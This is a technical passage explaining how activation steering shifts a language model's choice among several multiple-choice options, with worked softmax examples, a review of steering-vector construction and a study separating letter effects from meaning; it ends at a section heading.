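# Off-target effects when activation steering changes a language model's choice among several options

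## What it means to steer a choice, and what counts as an off-target effect

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by adding a vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the model's internal activations while it runs. It does not change the model's trained weights. Researchers have used it to make models more or less likely to refuse requests, flatter the user or invent facts, and to push a model towards one answer on a list. They often test it on multiple-choice questions because a letter is much easier to score than a paragraph.

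Many of these tests offer only two answers, but exam questions usually have four, and a question about social norms may allow "taboo", "normal" and "expected". With more than two options, a vector meant to move the model from one answer to another can also change the probability of the others. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, Tang, Duan and Cai (2026) measured this directly. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, write four-option questions together with the correct letter. They then took 200 cases in which that letter was A and steered towards B. At the layers with the best balance, up to 16% of the cases moved to B, while C and D received on average 3 to 6% each, or about 6 to 12% together.

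Some of that movement might occur with any push towards B, and some might be specific to the vector used. To tell the two apart, we need a baseline, which we can derive from how a model turns its internal state into probabilities.

### From a question to a probability for each letter

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, keeps a vector at every token position and updates it layer by layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector, the residual stream, as the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it. A vector that an experimenter adds at one layer stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it,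 so it can influence every layer that follows.

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) describes the last step in how a model answers a question with lettered options. One prompt says that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is, lists yellow, grey, blue and pink as A to D, and ends where the letter should come. The model takes the residual stream at that final position after the last layer, normalises it and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a raw score, or logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of these powers, so that the probabilities are positive and sum to one across the whole vocabulary. Wiegreffe and colleagues treat the most probable of the four letters as the model's choice.

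To answer correctly, the model has to choose the content (yellow) and attach it to the right letter, a step known as symbol binding. In the 32-layer Olmo 7B Instruct, layer 24 had the key causal role in selecting the letter, and later layers mostly carried the decision forward. *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) tracks this process by applying the unembedding to the residual stream after every layer and recording the logits for the option letters.

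Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so, as *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out for menus of options, a shift common to all tokens cancels from every comparison within the menu. Suppose a question has three answers, with logits of 1.10 for A, 0 for B and 0 for C. Raising e to those powers gives about 3, 1 and 1, so, ignoring tokens outside the list, A has a probability of 60% and B and C have 20% each. Adding five to all three logits would leave these percentages unchanged.

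### The standard recipe

Much of this literature builds on contrastive activation addition (CAA). Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues developed it in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), using two chat models that are now several generations old. Later papers often cite this work as Rimsky et al.

They started from questions with two answers, one showing the behaviour of interest (consenting to a change in how the model speaks, say) and one showing its opposite. Each question yielded two prompts, identical except for the answer letter at the end. They ran the model on both, recorded the residual stream at the position of that letter in one layer, and subtracted the recording for the unwanted answer (h⁻) from the recording for the wanted one (h⁺). The average of these differences over the whole set is the steering vector:

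v = average of (h⁺ − h⁻)

To steer, they multiplied the vector by a strength α and added it to the residual stream at a single layer, the injection layer, at every token position after the user's prompt:

h → h + αv

A negative α pushes the other way. On 50 held-out questions about corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), the 13-billion-parameter model gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with α = 1 and 0.45 with α = −1. Adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60, instead of raising it.

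Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, later justified the recipe theoretically by proving that adding the average difference brings unwanted activations closer to their wanted partners, in mean squared distance, than adding any other fixed vector. On seven behaviours, it also outperformed three other ways of building the vector. But the theorem covers only two sets of activations, and all seven tests had only two answers. The mean squared distance doesn't measure the effect on a third option, so the vector that minimises it can still make a third option more likely.

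Other versions differ in how they build the vector or where they add it. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, contrast pairs of situations instead of pairs of letters, such as a setting where a behaviour is taboo and one where people expect it. They add the vector only at the position just before the answer. Tang and colleagues add theirs within the question, before the model has written any options.

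### Why two options hide the problem

Panickssery and colleagues scored a choice by the probability of the answer that matched the behaviour. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) preferred the logit difference, which is the logit of the wanted answer minus that of the unwanted one, and noted that both scores put results in the same order. This must be true when there are only two answers, because the logit difference determines both probabilities. Any probability that one answer gains is lost by the other, so either score fully describes the change.

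A two-option test can still show that a steering vector works badly. Tan and colleagues ran CAA on 40 datasets at several strengths and found that in several datasets, steering shifted the model in the wrong direction on nearly half of the questions. The averages did not show this. Because such a test offers only two answers, it cannot detect a shift toward a third.

The early search for side effects had the same limit. To test whether steering damaged general knowledge, Panickssery and colleagues used MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects that normally offers four options. They drew ten questions per subject and cut each down to one correct and one incorrect answer. The average probability of the correct answer was 0.63 without steering and stayed between 0.57 and 0.65 with the different vectors. This is decent evidence that the model kept most of its knowledge, but the test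 could not measure how a vector would have redistributed probability among three wrong answers.

A list of three answers has two independent probabilities, and a list of four has three, so a single score can no longer describe the outcome. Researchers have nevertheless continued to score longer lists by pairs. Gao and colleagues use three labels (taboo, normal, expected), but their main measure is the margin between the label the vector should promote and the one it should demote. This margin suits their purpose, which is to test whether a vector's effect depends on an answer's meaning or its letter, but it leaves out the third label.

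### The baseline and the departure from it

The three-answer example shows what a pair score can miss. B, the intended answer, is the target option. A and C are off-target options, even though the model preferred A before steering. Suppose steering raises B's probability from 20% to 60%. The remaining 40% can be split between A and C in many ways, and the table shows three of them.

| | A | B (target) | C | Ratio of A to C |
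|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 60% | 20% | 20% | 3.0 |
| Only B's logit rises | 30% | 60% | 10% | 3.0 |
| C loses less than its share | 22% | 60% | 18% | 1.2 |
| C gains | 15% | 60% | 25% | 0.6 |

The row in which only B's logit rises, by 1.79, is the baseline. The probabilities of A and C fall because the total must remain 100%, but each keeps the same fraction of its original probability (here half), so the ratio between them does not change. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) proves that adding c to one token's logit raises the logarithm of that token's odds by exactly c. In the example, B's odds rise sixfold, from 1:4 to 3:2, and the natural logarithm of six is 1.79.

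An off-target effect is a change in the probabilities of the off-target options beyond this proportional loss. Both of the lower rows contain one. In the first of them, C falls, but only to 18%, when a proportional loss would have taken it to 10%. A researcher who looks only for options that rise would miss this effect.

All three outcomes score the same if the measure is B's probability. The margin between B and A is a worse measure. On a logarithmic scale, it grows by 1.79 in the baseline case and by 2.48 when C gains, because A loses more in the second case. Someone comparing two vectors by that margin would therefore prefer the one that moved part of A's probability to the wrong answer.

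Economists know the baseline pattern as independence from irrelevant alternatives, meaning that the ratio between two options' probabilities does not depend on what else is available. Their standard model of choice among several alternatives, the logit model, uses the same formula as softmax. Train (2003), in *Logit*, traces the formula to Luce, who derived it from this independence assumption in 1959. Purdue University's *Nested logit lecture* points out that a logit model with only two outcomes can never violate the assumption, which is the same blind spot that two-option tests of steering have.

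The parallel needs some care, because softmax follows the rule both before and after steering. When the ratio of A to C changes, the vector has changed the gap between their logits, but the probabilities alone do not show which logit moved. In the last row of the table, C's logit may have risen while A's stayed the same, or A's may have fallen while C's stayed the same. A vector made by subtracting activations for A could plausibly do the latter.

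A sensible chooser may depart from the baseline. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) gives the example of a choice between "dog" and "cat", each with probability one half. When "feline" is added to the list, the logit model assigns a third to each word, although someone undecided between dogs and cats would presumably still say "dog" half the time. Answers that overlap in meaning should move together. If a vector promotes "expected" over "taboo", some extra probability for "normal" may only mean that the vector has captured approval in general. The baseline shows which changes follow from the arithmetic alone. Other changes need an explanation, but it may be a harmless one.

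An off-target effect can also have little to do with the meaning of the answers. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports experiments on Gemma-3-4B-PT, a small open model from Google, with a fixed vector built to favour correct answers. The vector favoured whichever answer started with the higher probability, whether correct or wrong. If the pattern holds with more than two options, a strong runner-up would gain on weaker options even when it is not the target. Researchers could not detect this without the starting probabilities.

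### Side effects outside the list

Off-target effects in this sense concern the listed answers, but steering can also shift probability to tokens outside the list, such as a line break or the first word of an apology or explanation. Rescaling the letters' probabilities to sum to one hides this shift. Suppose the letters in the example together held 95% of the full probability before steering and 50% afterwards. B's share of the list still rises from 20% to 60%, but its actual probability rises only from 19% to 30%, and the model would now produce something not on the list half the time. Wiegreffe and colleagues plot the highest-scoring token outside the list alongside the letters, which makes such a shift visible.

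The same vector may alter behaviour on entirely different tasks, and a test that asks for one letter may not detect these effects. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports an average coherence score of 49.3 for steered text, compared with about 88 for text the model wrote when prompted for the same trait. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) finds that steering one behaviour changes others in systematic but highly asymmetric ways. The size of the change depends largely on the affected behaviour, whereas its direction depends on both the steered and the affected behaviour.

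In some experiments, steering changes the options themselves. Tang and colleagues had a model write multiple-choice questions while it was being steered. In one case, it kept the wording of a question about the study of organisms and their environment and moved the correct answer, "Ecology", from A to B, but it also replaced a wrong answer, "Environmental science", with "Evolutionary biology". In another case, the unsteered model asked for the world's largest desert, with the Sahara as answer A, while the steered model asked for the largest continent, with Asia as answer B. Both count as successful shifts from A to B if only the letters are counted, but the set of answers changed in both cases, and in the second the question did too.

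## Working out where the probability goes

The baseline in the previous section came from raising one logit and leaving the others alone. A steering vector normally changes every option's logit, each by a different amount. The softmax function then determines how much probability each option gains or loses.

### From logits to gains and losses

Suppose that steering at strength α adds α·sᵢ to the logit of option i. The number sᵢ is the push on that option, positive if the vector raises its logit and negative if the vector lowers it. Because softmax raises e to the power of each logit, adding αsᵢ multiplies the option's weight by exp(αsᵢ), which is another way of writing e to the power αsᵢ. If pᵢ is the probability before steering, the probability afterwards is

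pᵢ(α) = pᵢ · exp(αsᵢ) / Σⱼ pⱼ · exp(αsⱼ)

The sum in the denominator runs over all options. Differentiating with respect to α gives the rate at which the probability changes as the strength grows:

dpᵢ(α)/dα = pᵢ(α) · (sᵢ − s̄)

Here s̄ is the average push, with each option weighted by its current probability. An option gains probability while its push is above this average and loses probability while it is below. It can gain even if its own logit falls, as long as the logits of more probable options fall faster. *F-GRPO* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, uses the same identity to show that a group of options can gain or lose probability when none of its logits has moved.

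The formula also makes each change proportional to the option's current probability, so if two options get the same push, the more probable one gains more. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) reports a similar pattern across the whole vocabulary of four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. As long as the steered text stayed mostly fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to the 2.5% of tokens that had been most probable before steering. Random vectors had a similar effect. But that 2.5% contains thousands of tokens, so the result does not predict how a vector will divide probability among four letters that are all near the top.

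### A vector that only suppresses the old favourite

Suppose the model gives A 60%, B 20%, C 15% and D 5% on a question, and B is the target option. If the vector lowers A's logit by 1 and leaves the other three alone, the pushes are −1, 0, 0 and 0. The average push, weighted by probability, is −0.6, and B, C and D are all above it.

At α = 2, A's weight shrinks from 0.60 to 0.60 × exp(−2), or about 0.08. The four weights now sum to 0.48, and dividing by that sum gives A 17%, B 42%, C 31% and D 10%. B is now the most likely answer, so a count of changed answers would record a success. But the probabilities of C and D have also roughly doubled, and together they gained as much of A's lost probability as B did.

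Increasing the steering strength α does not improve that split. A's probability approaches zero, and the others approach 50%, 37.5% and 12.5% because they keep their original proportions. If the goal had been to make the model choose C, the same vector would have changed its answer from A to B.

The margin between B and A would again not reveal the problem, because a vector that raised B's logit by 2 and left the other logits unchanged would produce the same margin. That vector would leave A with 26%, B with 65%, C with 7% and D with 2%.

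Adding the same amount to all four pushes leaves the four percentages unchanged, so pushes of 0, 1, 1 and 1 would give the same percentages as −1, 0, 0 and 0. These percentages alone are therefore not enough to tell whether the vector suppresses A or promotes the other three options equally. Tokens outside the list can be used to distinguish the two cases if the vector does not push them directly. Their probability rises when the vector suppresses A and falls when it promotes the other options.

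Raising only B's logit can only lower the probabilities of C and D. Tang and colleagues found moves to C and D when steering from A to B, so something else must have caused them, even if it was only random variation between runs.

### A vector that pushes every option

Now suppose the vector pushes A by −1, B by 1, C by 0.6 and D by −0.2, with the same starting probabilities as before.

| Strength α | A | B (target) | C | D | Average push |
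|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 20% | 15% | 5% | −0.32 |
| 1 | 20% | 50% | 25% | 4% | 0.44 |
| 2 | 4% | 71% | 24% | 2% | 0.81 |
| 3 | 1% | 81% | 18% | 1% | 0.91 |

D's push is negative but above the initial average push of −0.32, so D gains very slightly at first, reaching about 5.05% near α = 0.15 before declining. C gains far more. It peaks at 26% near α = 1.3, where the average push reaches C's push of 0.6, and then declines.

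The average push always rises with α, because steering keeps moving probability towards the options with higher pushes. Its rate of increase is the variance of the pushes, which cannot be negative, so an option that has started to lose probability keeps losing it as α increases. Only B, the option with the highest push, gains probability at every strength.

The choice of test strengths therefore matters. C returns to its original 15% at about α = 3.6, when B has 85%. Comparing only α = 0 with α = 3.6 would show no change in C, although C rises by 11 percentage points and then falls back in between. Even at α = 3.6, C is well above the 3% it would have under the proportional baseline.

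B's share of all the probability gained rises from 75% at α = 1 to 95% at α = 3, but this share does not show how steering changes the balance among the other options. The ratio of C's probability to A's grows by a factor of exp(1.6α), and C ends up with almost all the probability that B does not have. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) also reports that ordinary additive steering distorts the rest of the distribution as the target's probability approaches one, and proposes an alternative called dual steering.

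### Where the pushes come from

In the simplest case, a researcher adds the steering vector just before the unembedding, and we ignore normalisation. An option's output direction is then the unembedding row for its letter, and the push on the option is the dot product of that row with the steering vector.

A vector built by subtracting activations for A from activations for B will usually push down A, the old favourite, which raises the probability of every other option. If C's output direction overlaps with B's, the vector also pushes C up directly. Removing these pushes in the second example separates their effects. At α = 1, C has 25%. It would have 19% without the negative push on A, 16% without its own positive push, and 11% without either. Here the two pushes together add more to C's probability than the sum of what each adds alone.

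*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tested how well the unembedding predicts a steering vector's effect. Across three models, the target token's score under the unembedding correlated with the rise in that token's probability (rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.84). Billa argues that the changes become unpredictable when the vector points at unrelated tokens. The test used concepts with two classes of answer and tracked the target, so it supports the account of B's gain better than the account of C's. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) uses a similar linear argument to explain why overlap should spread side effects, but only to motivate its experiments.

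Most researchers add the vector much earlier, so the layers after the injection layer transform it. For a small vector, these layers act roughly like a single matrix, the Jacobian, which converts a change in the residual stream into changes in the logits. Multiplying the Jacobian by the steering vector gives the push on each logit. But the later layers are nonlinear, so the Jacobian depends on the prompt, and the same vector can produce different pushes on different questions.

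For each of 50 concepts, Shafran and Geva calculated the direction that would most effectively promote the concept's words in each of several contexts. In early layers, the best directions for the same concept were almost at right angles. In most of the models, their cosine similarity stayed below 0.2 in later layers (identical directions would score 1). A direction taken from one context kept at most 40% of its alignment with the concept in another, and poorly aligned vectors sometimes suppressed the concept. A vector could therefore promote C on one question and suppress it on the next, and an average over both questions would hide the two effects.

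### A theory of steering strength

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove what the softmax formula implies for a simplified language model. They divide the vocabulary into separate groups of equal size, called concepts. In their example, the nine tokens are three lowercase letters, three capitals and three Greek letters. Each context, such as "aab", contains tokens from only one concept, and a token is more likely to follow a context from its own concept than one from another concept.

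The model stores a vector for each context and multiplies it by a matrix to get the logits. It has no attention layers or normalisation. Taimeskhanov and colleagues assume perfect training, so the model's probabilities exactly match the frequencies in its training data. They build the steering vector in the usual way, by contrasting contexts that belong to the target concept with contexts that do not.

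Because every step is linear, the training data alone determine the push on each token. The push equals the token's average log probability after the positive contexts minus its average log probability after the negative ones. Tokens in the target concept always have a positive push. An off-target token has a negative push if its concept appears among the negative contexts and zero push otherwise.

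They then prove that, as α rises from very negative to very positive values, most tokens' probabilities rise to a single peak and then fall. The tokens with the highest push rise throughout, and those with the lowest fall throughout. Every off-target token peaks at a lower strength than every target token. All of this follows because the average push rises with α and passes the lower pushes first. Some tokens peak at negative strengths, so they only fall as α rises from zero.

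According to the theory, an ideal contrast between B and A on a four-option question pushes A by −1, B by 1, and C and D by zero, if A and B respond equally strongly. The average push is B's probability minus A's, so C and D gain probability as long as A is more likely than B. With the starting probabilities used above, C peaks at 16.8% and D at 5.6% when A and B become equally likely, near α = 0.55.

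At α = 1.10, A and B have swapped their starting probabilities, and C and D are back at exactly 15% and 5%. There is still an off-target effect relative to the proportional baseline, although many experimenters would call this result perfect. A push on B alone would have cut C to 7.5% and D to 2.5%. A vector that suppresses A can prevent such losses in the other options, as well as raise their probabilities.

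The order of the peaks depends on the assumption that concepts never overlap. In the simplified model, no off-target token can have a positive push, so C could not have the push of 0.6 from the earlier example. In general, the peaks follow the order of the pushes. If an off-target option had a higher push than the target, it would peak later than the target or take all the probability. Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is unrealistic, because contexts can mix several concepts and abstract concepts rarely correspond to well-defined sets of tokens.

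### What happens to whole concepts

Theorem 3.6 covers the combined probability of all tokens in a concept. For the target concept, this probability rises along an S-shaped curve as α increases. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (2024) had already derived a lower bound on steered behaviour with the same kind of shape.

For a concept that contains neither the tokens with the highest push nor those with the lowest, the theorem conflicts with the explanation printed below it. According to the explanation, the change in the concept's probability "converges back to its unsteered value". In the theorem, the change converges to minus the concept's average starting probability per token, which means the concept's probability goes to zero. The proof in the appendix confirms this.

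The difference matters when choosing a steering strength. In the second worked example, C's push is between the highest and the lowest. Its probability falls back to its original 15% near α = 3.6 and continues down to about 1% at α = 10, whereas under the printed explanation it would settle at 15%.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) had predicted from a theorem that off-target concepts would keep a constant probability. Taimeskhanov and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to the theorem's stronger assumptions, which include concept directions at right angles to each other. They add that experiments based on sampled text can miss changes, because a concept's words may become more likely but still be too rare to appear in the samples.

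### The cost in prediction quality

Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts text: it is the average negative log probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, near α = 0, steering increases it by

½ · (average variance of the pushes) · α²

The average weights each context by how often it occurs. The term proportional to α vanishes because a perfectly trained model is at the minimum of its loss, where the slope is zero.

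In the second worked example, the variance before steering is 0.75. If the original probabilities were correct, steering would raise the loss by about 0.004 at α = 0.1 and 0.016 at α = 0.2, so doubling a small strength roughly quadruples the increase. The approximation fails at higher strengths. At α = 3 it gives an increase of 3.4, while the exact figure is 2.6.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues' conclusion that steering necessarily harms overall performance depends on the assumption of perfect training. If a model's probabilities were slightly wrong, the slope of the loss at zero steering might not be zero, and a small step in the right direction could reduce the loss. Cross-entropy also cannot measure off-target effects, because the variance of the pushes includes the intended gap between B and A, so even a vector that raised only B would increase the loss.

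### Very large strengths

In the simplified model, the tokens with the highest push eventually take all the probability. A real transformer behaves differently because it normalises the residual stream to a standard size before each layer and again before the unembedding. However large α becomes, the later layers receive inputs of limited size, so their contributions are limited, while αv grows until it dominates the rest of the stream. The final normalisation then removes the length of αv and leaves only its direction.

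Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, as the steering strength α grows, the logits approach those of the normalised steering vector passed through the unembedding. These limits are finite, so several tokens may keep some probability. They also don't depend on the prompt, so on a multiple-choice test each of the four letters' probabilities would stay the same from question to question. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest a two-step rule for choosing α, which first excludes strengths this large.

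### Tests on eleven models

The eleven models range from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion. The others are three sizes of GPT-2, two of Gemma 3, two smaller versions of Qwen 3, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered them towards twelve traits and topics, including joy, evil, lying and mathematics. To make each vector, they had Gemma 3 12B write 500 passages showing the trait or topic, then subtracted the average activation on 500 other texts from the average activation on those passages. In the main experiments, the model to be steered wrote the other texts from an empty prompt, and the researchers added the vector at a middle layer at every prompt position.

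Most of the tokens that Taimeskhanov and colleagues tracked rose and then fell in probability, while a few kept rising, as the theory predicts. But each plot included only the eight tokens that were most probable under strong steering (α = 200). Most of these were related to the target concept, and off-target tokens that peak early and then disappear would not be among them. The researchers did plot off-target tokens at negative strengths, and these also rose and then fell. The prediction that matters most for multiple-choice tests, an early off-target peak at positive strength, is therefore almost untested.

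There is a hint of such a peak in a measurement error. When Gemma 3 1B was steered towards evil, the amount of text that another model classified as evil rose early, dipped, then rose again. The early text contained only loosely related words, such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge model had wrongly counted as evil. Stricter instructions for the judge removed most of the early rise. The loosely related words had apparently appeared first and then been replaced by the target, as C is in the worked example.

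The S-shaped curve for whole concepts appeared more often than not, but it was less regular for difficult concepts such as lying and for vectors added in early layers, which also promoted fewer words related to the concept. Under strong steering, the tokens with the most extreme log-odds dominated at the final layer but generally not at middle layers. The theory seems to describe the shape of the curves better than it predicts which token dominates.

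The results for cross-entropy were more consistent. In every model, the loss on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped around α = 0 and levelled off at large steering strengths, as the theory predicts.

### What the linear account leaves out

The formula assumes that the push on each option stays constant as α grows, which is a reasonable approximation for small changes. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports an error of about 5% when a linear approximation replaces a single transformer layer and the change is small. But a vector added in the middle of a model passes through many layers, and their errors can accumulate. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) compares linear approximations taken at different inputs to Gemma-2-2B. The approximations agree fairly well in early and late layers and less well in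 the middle ones, where many researchers steer.

Normalisation can move probability between options even when the steering vector doesn't directly change any of their logits. Part of the vector may point in a direction that the unembedding ignores. That part still lengthens the residual stream, so the final normalisation shrinks everything else. If this halved all the logits in the worked example, the probabilities would change from 60%, 20%, 15% and 5% to about 42%, 24%, 21% and 12%. The options would stay in the same order, but D's probability would more than double.

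Some neurons already work this way. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes a final-layer neuron that has little direct effect on the logits but flattens the distribution by increasing the scale that normalisation divides by. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) finds similar neurons in Llama 2 7B. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that disabling such neurons had almost no effect on the loss of models without normalisation, which confirms that the neurons act through normalisation.

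It is an open question whether steering vectors flatten the choice among listed options to the same degree. The question probably matters most at high steering strengths. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) finds that additive steering lengthens activations only mildly at low and moderate strengths, but considerably more at high ones.

A single fixed direction may also represent some behaviours poorly, as Braun (2026) suggests in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. Across 36 two-option datasets, Braun found that steering was less reliable when the differences between paired activations pointed in different directions. With more than two options, the same mismatch could also make steering's effects on the off-target options vary, though two-option datasets can't be used to test this.

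Strong steering can also take activations outside the range in which the model normally works. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models the resulting loss of usefulness as a decay that begins as activations leave this range, and its curves typically account for more than 97% of the variation in the measurements. In *What Can We Actually Steer?*, expression of the steered trait rose at low steering strengths, peaked and then declined, whereas in the simplified model the target concept keeps rising. The target option's probability might likewise peak and then fall in a multiple-choice test. With constant pushes, that can happen only if some other token, whether or not it is one of the options, has a higher push than the target.

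## Building the vector and testing what it follows

The push on each option depends on what the researcher subtracts from the target's activations when building the vector. With two options there is only one rival to subtract, but with four the researcher can subtract activations for one rival, for all the rivals together, or for text unrelated to the question.

### What to subtract

In an idealised case, the activations for an answer raise that answer's logit by 1 and leave the other options' logits unchanged. Subtracting A's activations from B's then changes the logits of A, B, C and D by −1, 1, 0 and 0. Subtracting the average of all three rivals' activations instead gives −1/3, 1, −1/3 and −1/3. A, C and D now get the same push, so the result matches the proportional baseline exactly.

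Subtracting unrelated text gives 0, 1, 0 and 0, which has the same effect within the list. But activations for B also contain whatever makes the model answer with a letter, and subtracting unrelated text does not remove it. The vector may therefore raise the probability of all four letters and lower that of tokens outside the list.

Options are rarely this separate. Suppose B and C overlap in meaning, as "expected" and "normal" do, so that activations for either one also raise the other's logit by 0.5. The table shows the effect of each contrast at the lowest strength that brings B to 60%.

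| | A | B (target) | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 60% | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| Proportional baseline | 30% | 60% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| B minus A | 13% | 60% | 23% | 4% |
| B minus the average of A, C and D | 24% | 60% | 14% | 2% |
| B minus unrelated text | 22% | 60% | 16% | 2% |

All three vectors push up C as well as B, so C ends up well above the baseline. Subtracting A alone works worst because C also gains some of the probability that A loses. Subtracting all the rivals works slightly better than subtracting unrelated text because C is one of the rivals, and subtracting it cancels part of the push on C.

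Experiments on single words show that a vector built against one rival can fail when the model favors a different one. *AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) built vectors that steer Llama-3.1-8B from one noun to a related one, such as from "treasury" to "bank". The vector worked when the model would otherwise have written "treasury". When the model would have written "lender" or "branch", the output drifted to some other related word. The logit account predicts problems in these cases, because subtracting "treasury" does not suppress "lender".

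Averaging five such vectors, one for each of five rivals, raised the score on sentences that called for a rival from 0.66 to 0.79, on a scale from 0 to 2. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the first covers sentences for one rival and the second covers sentences for all five. On sentences for rivals left out of the average, the combined vector still scored 0.59. The score rates how clearly the text expresses the target, so it does not show which other words became more likely.

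Tang and colleagues also used a one-rival contrast to shift answers from A to B. They subtracted the average activation for questions where the model was heading towards A from the average for those where it was heading towards B. In a second version, they trained a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart. Neither version used questions where the model was heading towards C or D, so neither limited the vector's effect on those letters.

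There is also a theoretical reason to contrast the target answer with all its rivals. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) builds on an argument about why one direction should control a concept. If a model has learned the log odds of a concept against its complement, all directions that raise the concept's probability are parallel. The complement is the other answer on a two-option question, but all the other answers together on a longer list.

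*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes a common shortcut, which is to subtract the average over the whole dataset, including the target examples. If every answer has the same number of examples, this gives a shorter vector in the same direction as subtracting the rivals' average. But if 80% of the examples have A as their answer, the dataset average is mostly A, and the contrast moves back towards B minus A. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, avoid this by averaging within each class, then averaging the class averages.

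This contrast did better than the ordinary difference of averages in all three models they tested on AxBench, a benchmark that scores how well steered text expresses a concept. Their full method, which also filters the vector, achieved most of the available gain with a pool of five to ten rival concepts. But adding rivals does not correct for a badly chosen sample. When they drew about 90% of the examples from one topic, the unfiltered vector had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic's direction, and its score fell by 46%. In a multiple-choice study, the vector could likewise follow length or difficulty if the target answers were longer than the rivals or came from easier questions.

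If a study uses neutral text, it should closely match the target examples. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) compared subtracting nothing, subtracting ordinary negative examples, and subtracting the same prompt with only the cues for the target removed. With averaged vectors in Gemma-2-9B, the success rates were 29%, 60% and 86% respectively, and the three methods ranked in the same order in Llama and Qwen models. On a multiple-choice question, however, the matched prompt is the bare question, and the model already leans towards one answer to it. If that answer is usually A, subtracting the matched prompt also subtracts some of the model's leaning towards A.

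None of these studies measured how the three contrasts divide probability among listed options, so the argument for subtracting an equally weighted average of all the rivals, recorded in the same prompt format, is mainly arithmetic.

### Meaning or letter

A vector built from a good contrast may still represent something other than the intended difference. If the expected answer is C and the taboo answer is A in every example, then "expected minus taboo" is also "C minus A". Gao and colleagues separated these two explanations by keeping the vector fixed and changing which letter stood for which answer.

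They used NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviour as taboo, normal or expected depending on the circumstances. For example, cooking on a boat is taboo for the engineer and expected of the chef. They paired situations that shared a setting and a behaviour but had different labels, which gave three contrasts: taboo to normal, taboo to expected, and normal to expected. When building the vectors, they always used A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. They tested the vectors in four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on up to 512 held-out pairs per contrast.

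The table gives the average change in the logit gap between two answers, minus the change that random vectors of the same length produced. The "old letters" column uses the letters that stood for the target and its rival when the vector was built, and the "meaning" column uses the letters that stand for them now.

| A / B / C now stand for | Old letters | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| taboo / normal / expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
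| expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

A change of 4.63 multiplies the odds of the target against its rival by about 100. After the letters were reassigned among the answers, most of the effect stayed with the old letters, and in two cases the odds of the answer with the intended meaning fell. A test using only the original lettering would have suggested excellent control over the model's judgement of social norms.

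A vector that changed only the model's preference for letters would not have a meaning score of zero in every row. Suppose it raised the preference for one letter, lowered it for another by the same amount and left the third unchanged. Its meaning score, averaged over the three contrasts, would be zero when two answers swap letters and minus half its letter effect when all three answers change letters. Most of the measured scores are clearly higher than these values, so the vectors follow meaning to some extent.

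If the effect is the sum of a letter part and a meaning part, the five reassignments give averages of about 3.6 for letters and 1.0 for meaning, which together nearly equal the original score of 4.63. The calculation assumes that the three contrasts are equally strong, and the estimate for meaning ranges from about 0 to 2.2 across the five reassignments. The conclusion that around four fifths of the original score came from the letters is therefore only rough.

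### How an untargeted answer gains

Suppose we steer from taboo to expected on a question where the model gives taboo a 60% probability and the other two answers 20% each. The vector raises C's logit by 1.5 and lowers A's by 1.5, and we ignore its smaller effect, which follows meaning. The difference of 3.0 between the two changes matches the average letter effect in the second row of the table above, where A means expected, B taboo and C normal.

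| | Taboo | Normal | Expected (target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Steered, original letters | 11% | 16% | 73% |
| Steered, new letters | 39% | 58% | 3% |

Steering appears to work with the original letters, but with the new ones the same vector nearly eliminates the target and almost triples the probability of the off-target label "normal". The gain for "normal" in this example is inferred from the letter effect, because Gao and colleagues' margins leave out the third label.

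### Ruling out the row and the answer key

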